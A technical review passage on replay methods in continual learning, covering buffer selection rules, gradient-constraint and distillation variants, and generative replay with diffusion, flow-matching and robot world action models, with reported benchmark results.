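Within each class, the buffer can hold a random sample or a chosen one. The best-known rule for choosing is herding, which comes from iCaRL (incremental classifier and representation learning), a method from 2017. Let μ be the mean feature vector of all the class's training images. Herding picks examples one at a time, so that the mean of those picked stays as close to μ as possible:

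k-th pick = the x that minimises ‖μ − (1/k)(f(x) + sum of f over the first k − 1 picks)‖

Suppose a class has four images whose features are the single numbers 0, 2, 4 and 10, with mean 4. Herding picks 4 first, then 2, which makes the mean of the picks 3, and then 10, which makes it 5.3. The order matters when the class's quota shrinks, because the buffer drops the latest picks first.

### Whether clever selection beats random selection

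For many years the evidence favoured random selection, or at least gave little reason to abandon it. *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2024) compared six selection rules on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into two tasks, with buffers of 4% and 40%. The table shows mean accuracy in the task-incremental scenario.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 4% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 4% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
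|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 84.4 | 94.6 | 64.3 | 77.9 |
| IPM | 85.9 | 94.8 | 64.2 | 75.7 |
| GSS | 85.3 | 95.6 | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| Herding | 88.4 | 94.5 | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Goldilocks | 89.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 | 80.6 |

Maximum entropy, which stores the examples the network is least sure about, did worse than random selection every time, as did IPM, another published selection rule. GSS (gradient-based sample selection), which stores examples whose gradients point in diverse directions, beat random selection only with the larger buffer. Herding beat random selection only with the smaller one.

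Hacohen and Tuytelaars' own rule, Goldilocks, won in all four columns, beating random sampling by between 1.0 and 2.5 points. It relies on their finding that networks tend to forget first what they learned last. They define an example's learning speed as the fraction of training epochs (passes through the data) in which the network classifies it correctly. Goldilocks discards the fastest examples, which the network is likely to remember anyway, and the slowest, which it is likely to forget even with replay. It then samples at random from the rest. Small buffers do better with somewhat easier examples, so the best cut-offs depend on buffer size. Since the rule needs several epochs to measure learning speed, it cannot work on a stream of data that the network sees only once.

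A newer comparison, *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (Yanowsky and Weinshall, 2026), gives stronger evidence for selection in class-incremental learning. It tested coverage-based rules, which choose examples so that as many of a class's training images as possible lie close to a stored one in feature space. All the buffers were class-balanced, so the gains were in addition to any from class balance. The figures below are for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. They average the accuracy after every task, which makes them higher than final accuracy.

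| Rule | 100 stored images | 500 stored images | 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.7 | 54.1 | 65.1 |
| MaxHerding | 49.3 | 60.3 | 68.1 |
| MERS | 51.0 | 61.6 | 69.2 |

Yanowsky and Weinshall's method, MERS, measures coverage in two feature spaces, the classifier's and that of a second network trained without labels. This doubles the selection time and usually requires training the second network. But most of the gain comes from MaxHerding, a simpler rule that another group developed for choosing which images to label. At the smallest buffer size, MaxHerding accounts for 7.6 of the 9.3 points gained, and it needs no second network.

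*Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) states that selected sets with a fixed number of examples per class generally perform much better than reservoir sampling. It adds that such sets usually need up to 100 examples per class to stay competitive. Because the selected sets are also balanced across classes, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of balance.

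Outside image classification, the results are more mixed. In *SuRe* (2025), a study of replay for language models, storing the most surprising examples generally beat random selection, though not always with the smallest buffer. Its advantage grew with buffer size, whereas the advantage of selecting for coverage shrinks. *From Acting to Learning* (2026) tested nearly the reverse rule on learning agents, favouring experiences to which the model already gave a high probability. In two comparisons from early development tests, this scored 17.8 and 7.8 points below random selection. Matching the selections by type of action as well as by task cut the gaps to 4.8 and 3.0 points, so much of the shortfall probably came from a skewed mix of actions.

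When a replay buffer is filled at random, the results depend partly on which examples it happens to store. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) found that this could change a robot's retention of past tasks by about 20%. A comparison of selection rules therefore needs several random buffers as well as several random initialisations of the network.

For a small buffer of images, the evidence now supports balancing the classes first and then trying a coverage rule. With larger buffers, random selection within each class scores only a few points lower.

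### Choosing what to draw

The second choice is which stored examples to replay at each step. The standard method is to draw them uniformly at random. The main alternative, maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), replays the examples that the next update would harm most. It makes a trial update on the new batch and selects the stored examples whose loss rises most, which requires extra computation at every step.

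MIR also concentrates training on a small part of the buffer. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) found that 75% of MIR's draws on CIFAR-10 came from about 10% of the stored examples. They suggest that these examples may help keep the network away from harmful solutions, at the risk of more memorisation.

### The main variants

GEM (gradient episodic memory) uses stored examples to constrain the update instead of training on them directly. It computes a gradient for each old task and requires the update not to raise any of their losses, to a first approximation. If the new task's gradient breaks one of these constraints, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that satisfies them all. The cost grows with the number of tasks. A-GEM (averaged GEM) uses one combined gradient for all stored examples. If g_new · g_replay is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

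g = g_new − [(g_new · g_replay) / (g_replay · g_replay)] g_replay

For example, if g_new = (3, 0) and g_replay = (−1, 1), their dot product is −3 and the corrected gradient is (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to g_replay. If the dot product is zero or positive, A-GEM uses g_new unchanged.

DER++ (the improved version of dark experience replay) also stores the network's outputs. When an example enters the buffer, DER++ saves its logits z, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, give its loss as:

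L = L_new + α × mean ‖z − h(x)‖² + β × L_replay

Here h(x) is the current logits for a stored example, and L_replay is the ordinary loss on stored labels. The middle term is a form of distillation, but it doesn't require an old copy of the network. Some of the saved logits are poor because they come from different points in training, and the label term helps correct them. Setting α and β to 0.5 worked reliably.

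iCaRL combines herding and distillation with nearest-mean classification, using the average features of each class's stored examples. Unlike the methods in the previous section that store only class means, it can recompute those averages whenever the feature extractor changes.

The table shows Buzzega and colleagues' results on class-incremental CIFAR-10, with three buffer sizes. Sequential training scored 19.6% and joint training 92.2%.

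| Method | 200 images | 500 images | 5,120 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| A-GEM | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 |
| GSS | 39.1 | 49.7 | 67.3 |
| iCaRL | 49.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 |
| Experience replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

On CIFAR-10, only DER++ beat plain experience replay at every buffer size, and its lead fell from 20 points to 3 as the buffer grew. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lead grew from 2 points to 12. A buffer of 5,120 images holds 512 per class on CIFAR-10 but only about 26 on Tiny ImageNet, so the logits that DER++ stores still helped a lot there. In the task-incremental version of CIFAR-10, the two methods were within a point of each other with a buffer of 200 images.

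iCaRL led experience replay only with the smallest buffer. Van de Ven and colleagues likewise saw a clear advantage for iCaRL only when the buffer was relatively small. With 100 images per class, it scored 92.5% against 88.8% on class-incremental Split MNIST, but the two were level on Split CIFAR-100. Merlin and colleagues found that iCaRL with 200 stored images matched random replay with 800 on Split CIFAR-10. On CORe50, random replay won at every buffer size.

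### Why the plain method does so well

Plain experience replay trains the network on stored examples, while A-GEM, a gradient-constraint method, uses them only to change updates that would raise the loss on them. A-GEM therefore never trains the network to improve on those examples, and Chaudhry and colleagues found that it underfitted even the examples in its buffer. The difference between the methods is greatest in class-incremental learning, where the network must be trained to tell old classes from new ones. In that setting, van de Ven and colleagues measured accuracies of 65.1% for A-GEM on Split MNIST and 20.4% on Split CIFAR-100, against 88.8% and 37.6% for experience replay with the same stored images.

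The constraints are also valid only for small steps. They control the direction of an update but not its size, so a long step can raise the old loss even if it starts in a safe direction. Verwimp and colleagues found that GEM diverged in their class-incremental tests on every dataset except MNIST until they normalised its gradients to a small fixed size.

Storing examples at random also has a statistical advantage. The loss on a uniform sample is a noisy but initially unbiased estimate of the loss on all the old data. A selection rule deliberately changes the mix of examples, which biases the estimate, so it must reduce the noise enough to make up for that bias. This is harder with large samples because they have little noise to remove.

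Some of the early evidence for compute-heavy methods may also be due to how they were tested. Buzzega and colleagues note that GEM, GSS and similar methods had beaten experience replay when each task had only about 1,000 training examples. Learning quickly from little data helps on such tests, but it is a different skill from remembering. The advantage was not consistent on full datasets. Compute-heavy methods can also be very slow. GSS processed 0.73 examples a second and DER++ processed 3.71.

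### Overfitting to the buffer

A network that trains repeatedly on a few stored examples can memorise them without retaining the wider task. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this using two tasks, made of MNIST digits at different rotations, and a buffer of ten images, one per digit. The network scored 85% on the first task after training on it. Further training on the ten images alone reduced this to 40%.

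With the second task's data added, the network still memorised the ten images, with a loss near zero, but it kept more of its general ability on the first task when the rotations were similar. The new data acted as a regulariser, limiting how closely the network could fit the buffer. When the tasks conflicted, as when an upside-down 2 resembles a 5, accuracy fell to 30%, which was worse than training on the buffer alone. Replay still did better than training on the second task without it.

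Verwimp and colleagues explain both the success and the damage by studying the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the network's weights. They took the weights w₁ from the end of the first task and w₂ from the end of the second, and measured the first task's loss at points on the straight line between them:

w = (1 − a) w₁ + a w₂, with a running from 0 to 1

The loss rose steadily along the line, with no barrier. This suggests that replay keeps the network in the same low-loss region, or at least on its edge. The result held after five tasks, and two networks trained with different random buffers also ended up in the same region.

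When training on a new task begins, the weights move towards that task's solution until the loss on the old task rises enough to counteract this movement. They then follow the edge of the old task's low-loss region. This is a problem because training can only locate that edge using the stored examples, and a small buffer gives a poor estimate of it. On Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the final weights had zero loss on the stored examples but lay on a high-loss ridge for the first task's test data.

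Verwimp and colleagues therefore tried training for up to 20 extra steps on the buffer alone after each task, to move the weights back from the edge. The table shows accuracy over five tasks without and with these steps.

| Stored images in total | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.9 → 82.3 | 46.7 → 47.4 | 25.7 → 29.8 |
| 200 | 81.8 → 87.6 | – | – |
| 500 | 87.1 → 90.0 | 65.1 → 66.2 | 39.7 → 42.3 |
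| 1,000 | 90.2 → 91.8 | 70.7 → 70.8 | 46.6 → 47.4 |

The gains are largest with small buffers, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10 they are about the size of the variation between runs, and the researchers report results for the best number of extra steps found in a search, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. The extra steps may also help by reducing the bias towards the latest classes, if the buffer already holds equal numbers of examples from the latest and earlier classes.

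Data augmentation, which crops, flips or otherwise alters stored images each time they are replayed, is a remedy that needs fewer resources. Merlin and colleagues found it most useful with small buffers. A buffer that holds only a small fraction of the data can still contain enough examples. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), a reinforcement-learning study, a buffer of 5 million experiences from a stream of 900 million frames led to only slightly more forgetting than one of 450 million.

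### Bias towards the newest classes

Even with replay, a class-incremental network tends to score the newest classes too high, mainly because the training data are imbalanced. In the Split CIFAR-100 example above, the last task has 500 images for each new class and about 11 for each old one. The 1/N weighting gives every class the same total influence, but 11 images are still less varied than 500. Roy, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *CL3*, note that the bias appears when old and new classes look alike.

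Several remedies act on the output layer:

- BiC (bias correction) adjusts the scores of the new classes after training, replacing each score s with a × s + b. It fits the two numbers a and b on a small held-out set. Suppose a picture of a cat, an old class, scores 4.0 for "cat" and 4.6 for "cow", a new one. With a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, the cow score falls to 3.84 and the answer becomes correct. As long as a is positive, the ranking among the new classes stays the same.
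- LUCIR normalises features and class weights to the same length, so that a new class cannot win simply because its weights have grown larger. It also adds terms that separate the classes and limit changes to old features.
- ER-ACE computes the loss on new examples over the new classes only, so that these examples don't push down the scores of old classes. Replayed examples still compete across all classes.
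- iCaRL's nearest-mean rule avoids the problem at test time by not using the output layer's scores.

These corrections help when scores are systematically too high, but they cannot restore a distinction that the features no longer contain. If cats and cows have become mixed in feature space, raising every cat score will fix some errors and create others.

### Training from scratch on the buffer

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania proposed GDumb (greedy sampler and dumb learner) in 2020 as a deliberately crude baseline. It stores examples in a class-balanced buffer as the data arrive, without training on them. When someone needs predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. Verwimp and colleagues recount that GDumb outperformed a wide range of continual learning methods.

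The result casts doubt on the benchmarks, because GDumb trains only on the examples it stored. A method with the same buffer that scores no higher has shown no benefit from training on the full stream. High accuracy on such a benchmark may reflect only how much a network can learn from the buffer.

Verwimp and colleagues attribute GDumb's success to training a new network. Replay tends to keep a network in the first task's low-loss region, where solutions that suit every later task are harder to find, whereas training a new network isn't confined to that region. In their view, GDumb therefore measures the buffer's potential, though it doesn't show whether earlier learning helps with later tasks.

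Merlin and colleagues found GDumb competitive on Split MNIST with a large buffer, and considerably faster to train, but ineffective on Split CIFAR-10 and CORe50. The comparison with GDumb is therefore worth repeating on each new problem. If a network trained from scratch on the buffer matches the continual learner, retraining whenever the buffer changes is simpler, provided there is time.

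## Replaying generated examples

Some projects lack the space or permission to keep a memory buffer, and some models come without their training data. Instead of storing old examples, generative replay trains a second model to produce similar ones. It works very well on handwritten digits but much less well on photographs, largely because the generator is also a network that has to learn the tasks in sequence.

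### Deep generative replay step by step

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, set out the standard procedure. It uses a classifier, which solves the tasks, and a generator, which imitates their inputs:

1. Train the classifier on the first task's labelled images, and the generator on the images alone.
2. When a new task arrives, freeze a copy of both networks.
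3. Sample images from the frozen generator.
4. Label them with the frozen classifier.
5. Train the current classifier on a mixture of new real images and old generated ones.
6. Train the current generator on the same mixture, so that it can produce both old and new images.
7. Discard the new task's data and the frozen copies, and return to step 2 for the next task.

The classifier's loss is the usual weighted sum of a new-data term and a replay term, which uses the old classifier's outputs as targets for the generated images.

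Step 6 is necessary because a generator trained only on new images would forget how to produce the old ones. If the generator reproduced the old inputs perfectly, the procedure would amount to replaying all the old data with the old classifier's labels.

Shin and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. On class-incremental Split MNIST, their method performed almost as well as replaying all the real images. It matched replay of real images when the network learned MNIST and then photographs of house numbers, or the other way round.

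Replaying random noise labelled by the old classifier did not help. This method is essentially Robins's pseudorehearsal, which had worked on small problems with simple patterns. For images, the replayed inputs need to resemble the old data.

Labels can also come from the generator. A conditional generator takes a class as input and produces an example of it, so no classifier is needed to predict the label. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, compared the two designs for classification and found advantages for the conditional one. A conditional generator can also easily be asked for equal numbers of each class, whereas an unconditional generator may produce some classes rarely. The old classifier's probabilities can still serve as distillation targets.

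### How little replay is enough on MNIST

Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) showed in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* that generative replay does not need to rehearse a full artificial dataset for every old task, at least on MNIST. With that much rehearsal, each new task would take more computation than the last. They instead replayed a fixed number of images per training step, regardless of the number of earlier tasks, and then reduced that number.

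The generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE). It produces a new image by drawing random values for its compressed variables and running only the reconstruction half of the network.

Generative replay beat every non-replay method in class-incremental Split MNIST, including EWC, synaptic intelligence and LwF, even when it replayed one image per 128 new ones instead of the usual 128. In the task-incremental version, it remained competitive with them.

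The weighting may be part of the explanation. Under the 1/N rule, the single replayed image gets 80% of the weight in the loss on the fifth task. The network also sees 1,000 different generated images over 1,000 steps, whereas a buffer holding a handful of images would repeat the same ones.

Image quality also mattered surprisingly little. When Van de Ven and colleagues shrank the VAE's hidden layers to 10 units, the digits it generated were visibly poor, but accuracy fell only moderately.

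A control experiment shows why a few images, or poor ones, had been enough. After generating the images to replay, but before training on each new task, the researchers reset the classifier's weights to random values. The classifier then had to relearn every old task from those images, and using few or poor ones gave worse results than before. Without the reset, the weights already solve the old tasks, so replay only has to keep them from drifting away, which takes much less information than relearning the tasks.

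Retraining from scratch can work with a good buffer of real images, but it is a poor choice with generated images that are few or crude. In that case, it is better to continue training from the existing weights.

### Where the basic method breaks down

The same researchers then tried a domain-incremental sequence of 100 Permuted MNIST tasks. Generative replay beat synaptic intelligence for the first 10 tasks, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about 15. Masse and colleagues had earlier measured an accuracy of about 82% for synaptic intelligence after all 100 tasks. So on a long sequence, a regulariser that needs no generator can be much more accurate than generative replay.

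Generative replay performed poorly on more complex images, even on a short sequence. It did little to prevent forgetting on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, as in the 2022 comparison. It also failed in the task-incremental version, where EWC, synaptic intelligence and LwF prevented most forgetting.

The MNIST results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on photographs. A crudely generated 3 still has the shape of a 3, but a crude picture of a maple tree may lack the details that distinguish it from an oak. Van de Ven and colleagues add in their 2024 review that decent generators are hard to train on complex data, and also hard to train incrementally.

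### How errors compound

Incremental training accumulates errors because only the first generator is trained on real images of the first task. The second generator learns that task from the first one's samples, the third from the second one's, and so on. After N tasks, the first task has gone through N − 1 rounds of copying. Each generator adds errors of its own, and nothing in the procedure can correct them once the real data are gone.

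Suppose each round of copying preserves a fixed share of the first task's usable images and ruins the rest. The table shows how quickly the usable share would fall.

| Preserved per copy | After 5 tasks | After 15 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 87% | 37% |
| 95% | 81% | 49% | 0.6% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real errors may not accumulate at a constant rate. But they show why a generator that looks fine on five tasks can be useless on a hundred, and how much a small improvement in copying helps.

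Copying can be very accurate on easy data. Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five classifiers on MNIST, in which only the first learned from real images and each later one learned from its predecessor's generator and classifier. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% to 98.56%. The decline on 100 permuted tasks may therefore have a second cause besides copying errors, such as a generator of fixed size running out of capacity for so many unrelated sets of images, but the experiment does not separate the two.

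A badly chosen replay weight can produce a similar decline even if every sample is perfect. Suppose each new task gets half the training mixture and generated data the other half. After five tasks, the latest task makes up 50% of the mixture the generator has learned, and the first only 6.25%. Palma, Jones and colleagues point out in *Trajectory Replay* (2026) that any constant weight makes old tasks' shares shrink geometrically in this way. The 1/N rule avoids this by giving all tasks equal shares.

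### Diffusion models lose detail

Diffusion models produce much better images than small VAEs, so they are an obvious candidate for the generator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image x, adds a random amount of noise ε, and asks the network to predict that noise:

x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) ε

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here t measures how far the noising has gone, and α_t falls from near 1 (almost no noise) towards 0 (almost pure noise). To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The original sampler could take 1,000 steps per image, which is too slow for replay. A faster sampler, DDIM, uses far fewer steps, but its images tend to be blurrier.

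In *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023), Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues trained diffusion models on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two classes. With ordinary generative replay, the images of old classes became smoother and blurrier with every task. A T-shirt kept its outline but lost its fine detail, and one cat ended up as an extremely blurred shape.

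The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. On Fashion-MNIST, generative replay scored 211.8, while a model with no protection against forgetting scored 68.8. The unprotected model mostly produced the latest classes, but its images were sharp.

Blur accumulates because the training target is a generated image. The new model adds noise to that image and learns to recover it, including its blur. The next model learns this blur and adds more.

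Their remedy, generative distillation, changes the target. The old model still generates an image and training still adds noise to it, but the new model now learns to match the old model's noise prediction:

L_distil = ‖ε_old(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The generated image now determines only where the two models are compared. An imperfect image does less harm because the new model no longer treats it as the correct answer. The FID on Fashion-MNIST fell from 211.8 to 23.5, compared with 15.5 for joint training. Each training step took only 13% longer than with generative replay.

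Using 100 sampling steps per image instead of 2 improved generative replay's FID on Fashion-MNIST to 57.5, still more than twice that of generative distillation. Distillation achieved a better FID (38.9) even with pure noise as its input. So the old model's predictions preserve much of the information that ordinary generative replay loses.

Masip and colleagues chose the weight on the distillation term by running the whole Fashion-MNIST task sequence several times, which a real continual learner can't do. But the same weight worked well on CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't seem to depend on tuning the weight for each dataset.

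### Replaying the path instead of the image

*Trajectory Replay*, from October 2026, goes a step further and never finishes generating the old images. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The network learns a velocity v that moves a point from random noise at time 0 to an image at time 1. For a real image x₁ and a noise sample x₀, the training point and its target velocity are:

x_t = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀, with target x₁ − x₀

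When a new task arrives, the frozen old model starts from noise and moves towards an old image, but stops at a random time along the way. The new model learns to match the old velocity at that point. On the new task's real images, it learns the ordinary target. With λ as the weight of the old tasks, the best possible velocity at any point is:

v* = [λ p_old v_old + (1 − λ) p_new v_new] / [λ p_old + (1 − λ) p_new]

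Here p_old and p_new are the densities of old and new training points at that place and time. Where the old density is three times the new one and λ is 0.5, the result is three quarters old velocity and one quarter new. Palma and colleagues prove that following v* produces exactly the intended mixture of old and new images if the old model is accurate.

Stopping early halves the average number of steps along the path. When sampling stops early, an error in it shifts the point at which the models are compared, but the old model still computes its own velocity there.

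The table shows final FID after five tasks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and after three on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The figures for Masip and colleagues' methods differ slightly from those above. For the two flow methods, the weight λ was tuned on validation data at each task.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training (diffusion) | 67.7 | 53.6 | 105.8 |
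| Generative replay (diffusion) | 184.9 | 84.3 | 106.3 |
| Generative distillation (diffusion) | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Generative replay (flow) | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |
| Trajectory replay (flow) | 21.1 | 31.4 | 70.0 |
| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |

Trajectory replay is the best continual method in every column and comes fairly close to joint training on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, it trails joint training by about 19 points after only three tasks. The ImageNet-100 models also did not learn to produce images entirely from scratch, because they worked in the compressed image space of Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained generator.

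Validation data on old tasks may also be unavailable, but trajectory replay doesn't depend on them. With the equal-task weight, which needs no tuning, it scored 22.1, 38.6 and 70.4. That weight hurt ordinary generative replay far more, raising its FID on CIFAR-10 from 43.3 to 92.4. Tuning gave ordinary generative replay a smaller replay weight than equal weighting would, presumably because its samples were too poor for more replay to help.

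Generative distillation was less reliable than its early results suggested. Palma and colleagues also trained models on microscope images of cells from three experiments, done weeks apart under different staining and imaging conditions, and found that generative distillation did worse than sequential training. Trajectory replay reached a final FID of 17.2, compared with 22.2 for generative replay, and most of the improvement was on the oldest experiment (about 40 compared with 71).

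### What better generators do for a classifier

Those scores all measure the generated images. Someone who needs a classifier will care more about its accuracy, which improved less. When Masip and colleagues trained a classifier with their models' samples, generative distillation raised its final accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 50% to 72%. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy only from 26% to 31%, while joint training reached 77%.

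*GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) got much better results from diffusion on CIFAR-10, using a conditional generator. It also uses the current classifier to steer each generated old-class image towards a class from the new task. If the new task includes snowmobiles, for example, the generator might produce a fish against a snowy background. Such images lie near the boundary between old and new classes, where the classifier is most likely to forget.

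The table gives final class-incremental accuracy in per cent. Joint training here means training at each stage on all the real data so far.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 19.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Generative replay, VAE | 28.2 | 19.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Generative replay, diffusion | 59.0 | 28.3 | 15.9 | 23.9 |
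| GUIDE | 64.5 | 41.7 | 26.1 | 39.1 |
| Joint training | 86.4 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 50.6 |

Replacing the VAE with a diffusion model doubles accuracy on CIFAR-10, so poor image quality clearly limited the older method. On ten-task CIFAR-100, the same change adds only six points. GUIDE adds another ten, but accuracy is still less than half that of joint training. Doubling the number of tasks on CIFAR-100 lowers GUIDE's accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 8.9 for joint training, which is consistent with errors building up with each task.

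Replaying stored images is a strong baseline. In Buzzega and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, DER++ reached 64.9% accuracy with a buffer of 200 images, about the same as GUIDE, though the two studies used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. The 200 images need only about 0.6 megabytes uncompressed, so there is little reason to train a diffusion model for replay if a project is allowed to keep them.

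### Pretrained text-to-image generators

A generator that can already produce images of the old classes would avoid the chain of copying. *Class-Incremental Learning using Diffusion Model for Distillation and Replay* (Jodelet, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion in this way. The prompts combined each class's name with a dictionary definition, because "apple" alone could produce pictures of computers or shops. For CIFAR-100, they generated 500 images per class. The generator stayed frozen, so its images of the first classes were as good at the end as at the beginning.

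The generated images were a useful addition to real ones. In one test, a network learned half the classes of CIFAR-100 first and the rest in 25 steps, with five real images per class in its buffer. Adding generated images raised iCaRL's final accuracy from 20.3% to 40.4%. The gains were smaller, but still present, when the buffer held more real images.

Generated images did poorly as a replacement for real ones. Over ten steps, LUCIR ended at 51.4% with 20 real images per class and at 32.6% with 500 generated images per class and no real ones. Jodelet and colleagues attribute the lower result to remaining differences between generated and real images, and suggest that stronger augmentation might reduce them.

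It is also unclear what such an experiment demonstrates, because the old classes in effect come back into training from an outside source. Stable Diffusion can draw apples and crocodiles because it learned from a huge collection of captioned images, not because it remembers the continual learner's data. Earlier methods that used outside images chose ones from other classes, and Jodelet and colleagues present access to the same classes as the main advantage of their method.

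A large pretrained generator may already have been trained on pictures of the classes it replays, which is a fair advantage in an application but a misleading one in a benchmark. An application can reasonably use generated pictures of common objects with names, but the generator's training data may contain nothing like a factory's own components or the images from a hospital's particular scanner. As with pretrained encoders, a convincing test would use classes missing from the training data. A team that can use a large pretrained generator can usually also use a pretrained encoder, so it should compare replay with classifying by the class means of the encoder's features.

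Generative replay can be a problem for deepfake detectors, which have to tell real faces from synthetic ones, because it supplies synthetic faces labelled "real". In *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared four replay generators with similar FID scores. Detection suffered when the replay generator resembled the one that had made the fakes, because both left similar traces, but worked well when the two differed. Their solution reduces the weight of the "real" label when the two sources look alike, and relies more on separating replayed real faces from replayed fake ones, since both carry the same traces. The case is unusual, but it shows that a good FID doesn't guarantee useful replay, which depends on whether the generator preserves the features that the task needs.

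### Generated replay for robots

Generative replay has a more natural use in robotics, since companies often release a robot's control model without the demonstrations used to train it. Some recent control models, called world action models, can also generate their own replay examples. A world action model takes camera images and an instruction, then predicts the robot's next actions and what its cameras will see afterwards. By feeding its predictions back in as input, it can produce a complete imagined attempt at a task, called a rollout.

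*World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReGen, a method built on this ability. ReGen gives the model an old task's instruction and a real camera view from the new task, and the model generates the rest of the rollout, 16 actions at a time. Generation stops when the model predicts that the task is complete. ReGen adds ten such rollouts per old task to the new demonstrations.

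They tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The model first learned six tasks together and then four more one at a time. The table shows forgetting, measured as the percentage of a task's initial success rate lost to later training. LIBERO-Object varies the object, LIBERO-Goal the goal and LIBERO-Spatial the layout.

| Method | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
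| Sequential training | 82.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| EWC | 87.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| ReGen | 26.1 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| Replay of rollouts run in the simulator | 3.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Replay of real demonstrations | 4.8 | 7.2 | −0.3 |

ReGen cuts forgetting by more than half, though on LIBERO-Spatial it had to start from object layouts sampled from the old tasks. The rollouts in the fourth row also came from a trained model, but the simulator supplied the images and carried out the actions. They worked nearly as well as human demonstrations on two of the three sets, so ReGen's main weakness must be in the part it imagines.

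Govind and colleagues found two faults in the imagined rollouts. The images deteriorate over a long rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one, and they deteriorate further with each training stage. The actions can also fail to match the images. At the first stage, 83% of the imagined rollouts appeared to succeed, but only 42% succeeded when the simulator carried out their actions.

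Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, tackled the second fault by discarding bad rollouts. Their method, R2-WAM, generates 40 rollouts per task from the instruction alone and then does two things:

- A vision-language model finds the moment at which the robot completes the task and cuts off everything after it. Without this, the model keeps moving aimlessly, or picks the object up again, and replay would teach it to do so.
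- A simulator containing only the robot carries out the imagined actions. A program compares the robot's simulated motion with its motion in the imagined video, and R2-WAM keeps the 20 rollouts in which they agree best.

Neither step repairs a faulty rollout, but the motion check picks out better ones. In a separate test on 400 rollouts, the actions succeeded in 82.5% of the most consistent fifth and 41.2% of the least consistent fifth.

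The next table shows the average success rate over all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks after the model had learned them one by one.

| Replay data | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| None (sequential training) | 11.2% |
| ReGen-style rollouts | 68.0% |
| Raw rollouts | 76.1% |
| R2-WAM without the cut | 70.8% |
| R2-WAM without the motion check | 80.8% |
| R2-WAM | 94.0% |
| Real demonstrations | 94.0% |

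The 68.0% comes from a ReGen-style variant that Fang and colleagues built on their own model, not from ReGen itself. They started each rollout from a real image of the old task and cut it at completion, but did not use the motion check. The variant resembles the version of R2-WAM without that check, but that version started from imagined images and scored 80.8%. Starting from a real image brought no visible benefit, although scores with raw rollouts varied by almost nine points between training runs, so the difference may be partly chance.

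R2-WAM also avoids the chain of copying described earlier. It generates each task's rollouts once, soon after learning the task, and stores them for all later stages, so the first task's replay data are still first-generation copies when the model learns the tenth task. This again requires a buffer, though it holds generated data.

The method is also not quite "data-free", because for every task a person marks the right stopping point in one generated rollout as an example for the vision-language model. Removing that example cut the accuracy of the stopping points from 91% to 78%. The method also needs an exact model of the robot and its cameras. But the extra computing takes only about 18 minutes per task, compared with 1.8 hours of training.

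R2-WAM averaged 92.7% across all four LIBERO sets, compared with 94.6% for replaying real demonstrations. The gap was widest on the longest tasks (88.9% against 94.1%), which fits the idea that small disagreements between actions and images build up over time. On a physical robot that learned five sandwich-making tasks, R2-WAM completed 89.5% of the scored steps, and replaying real demonstrations completed 91.8%.

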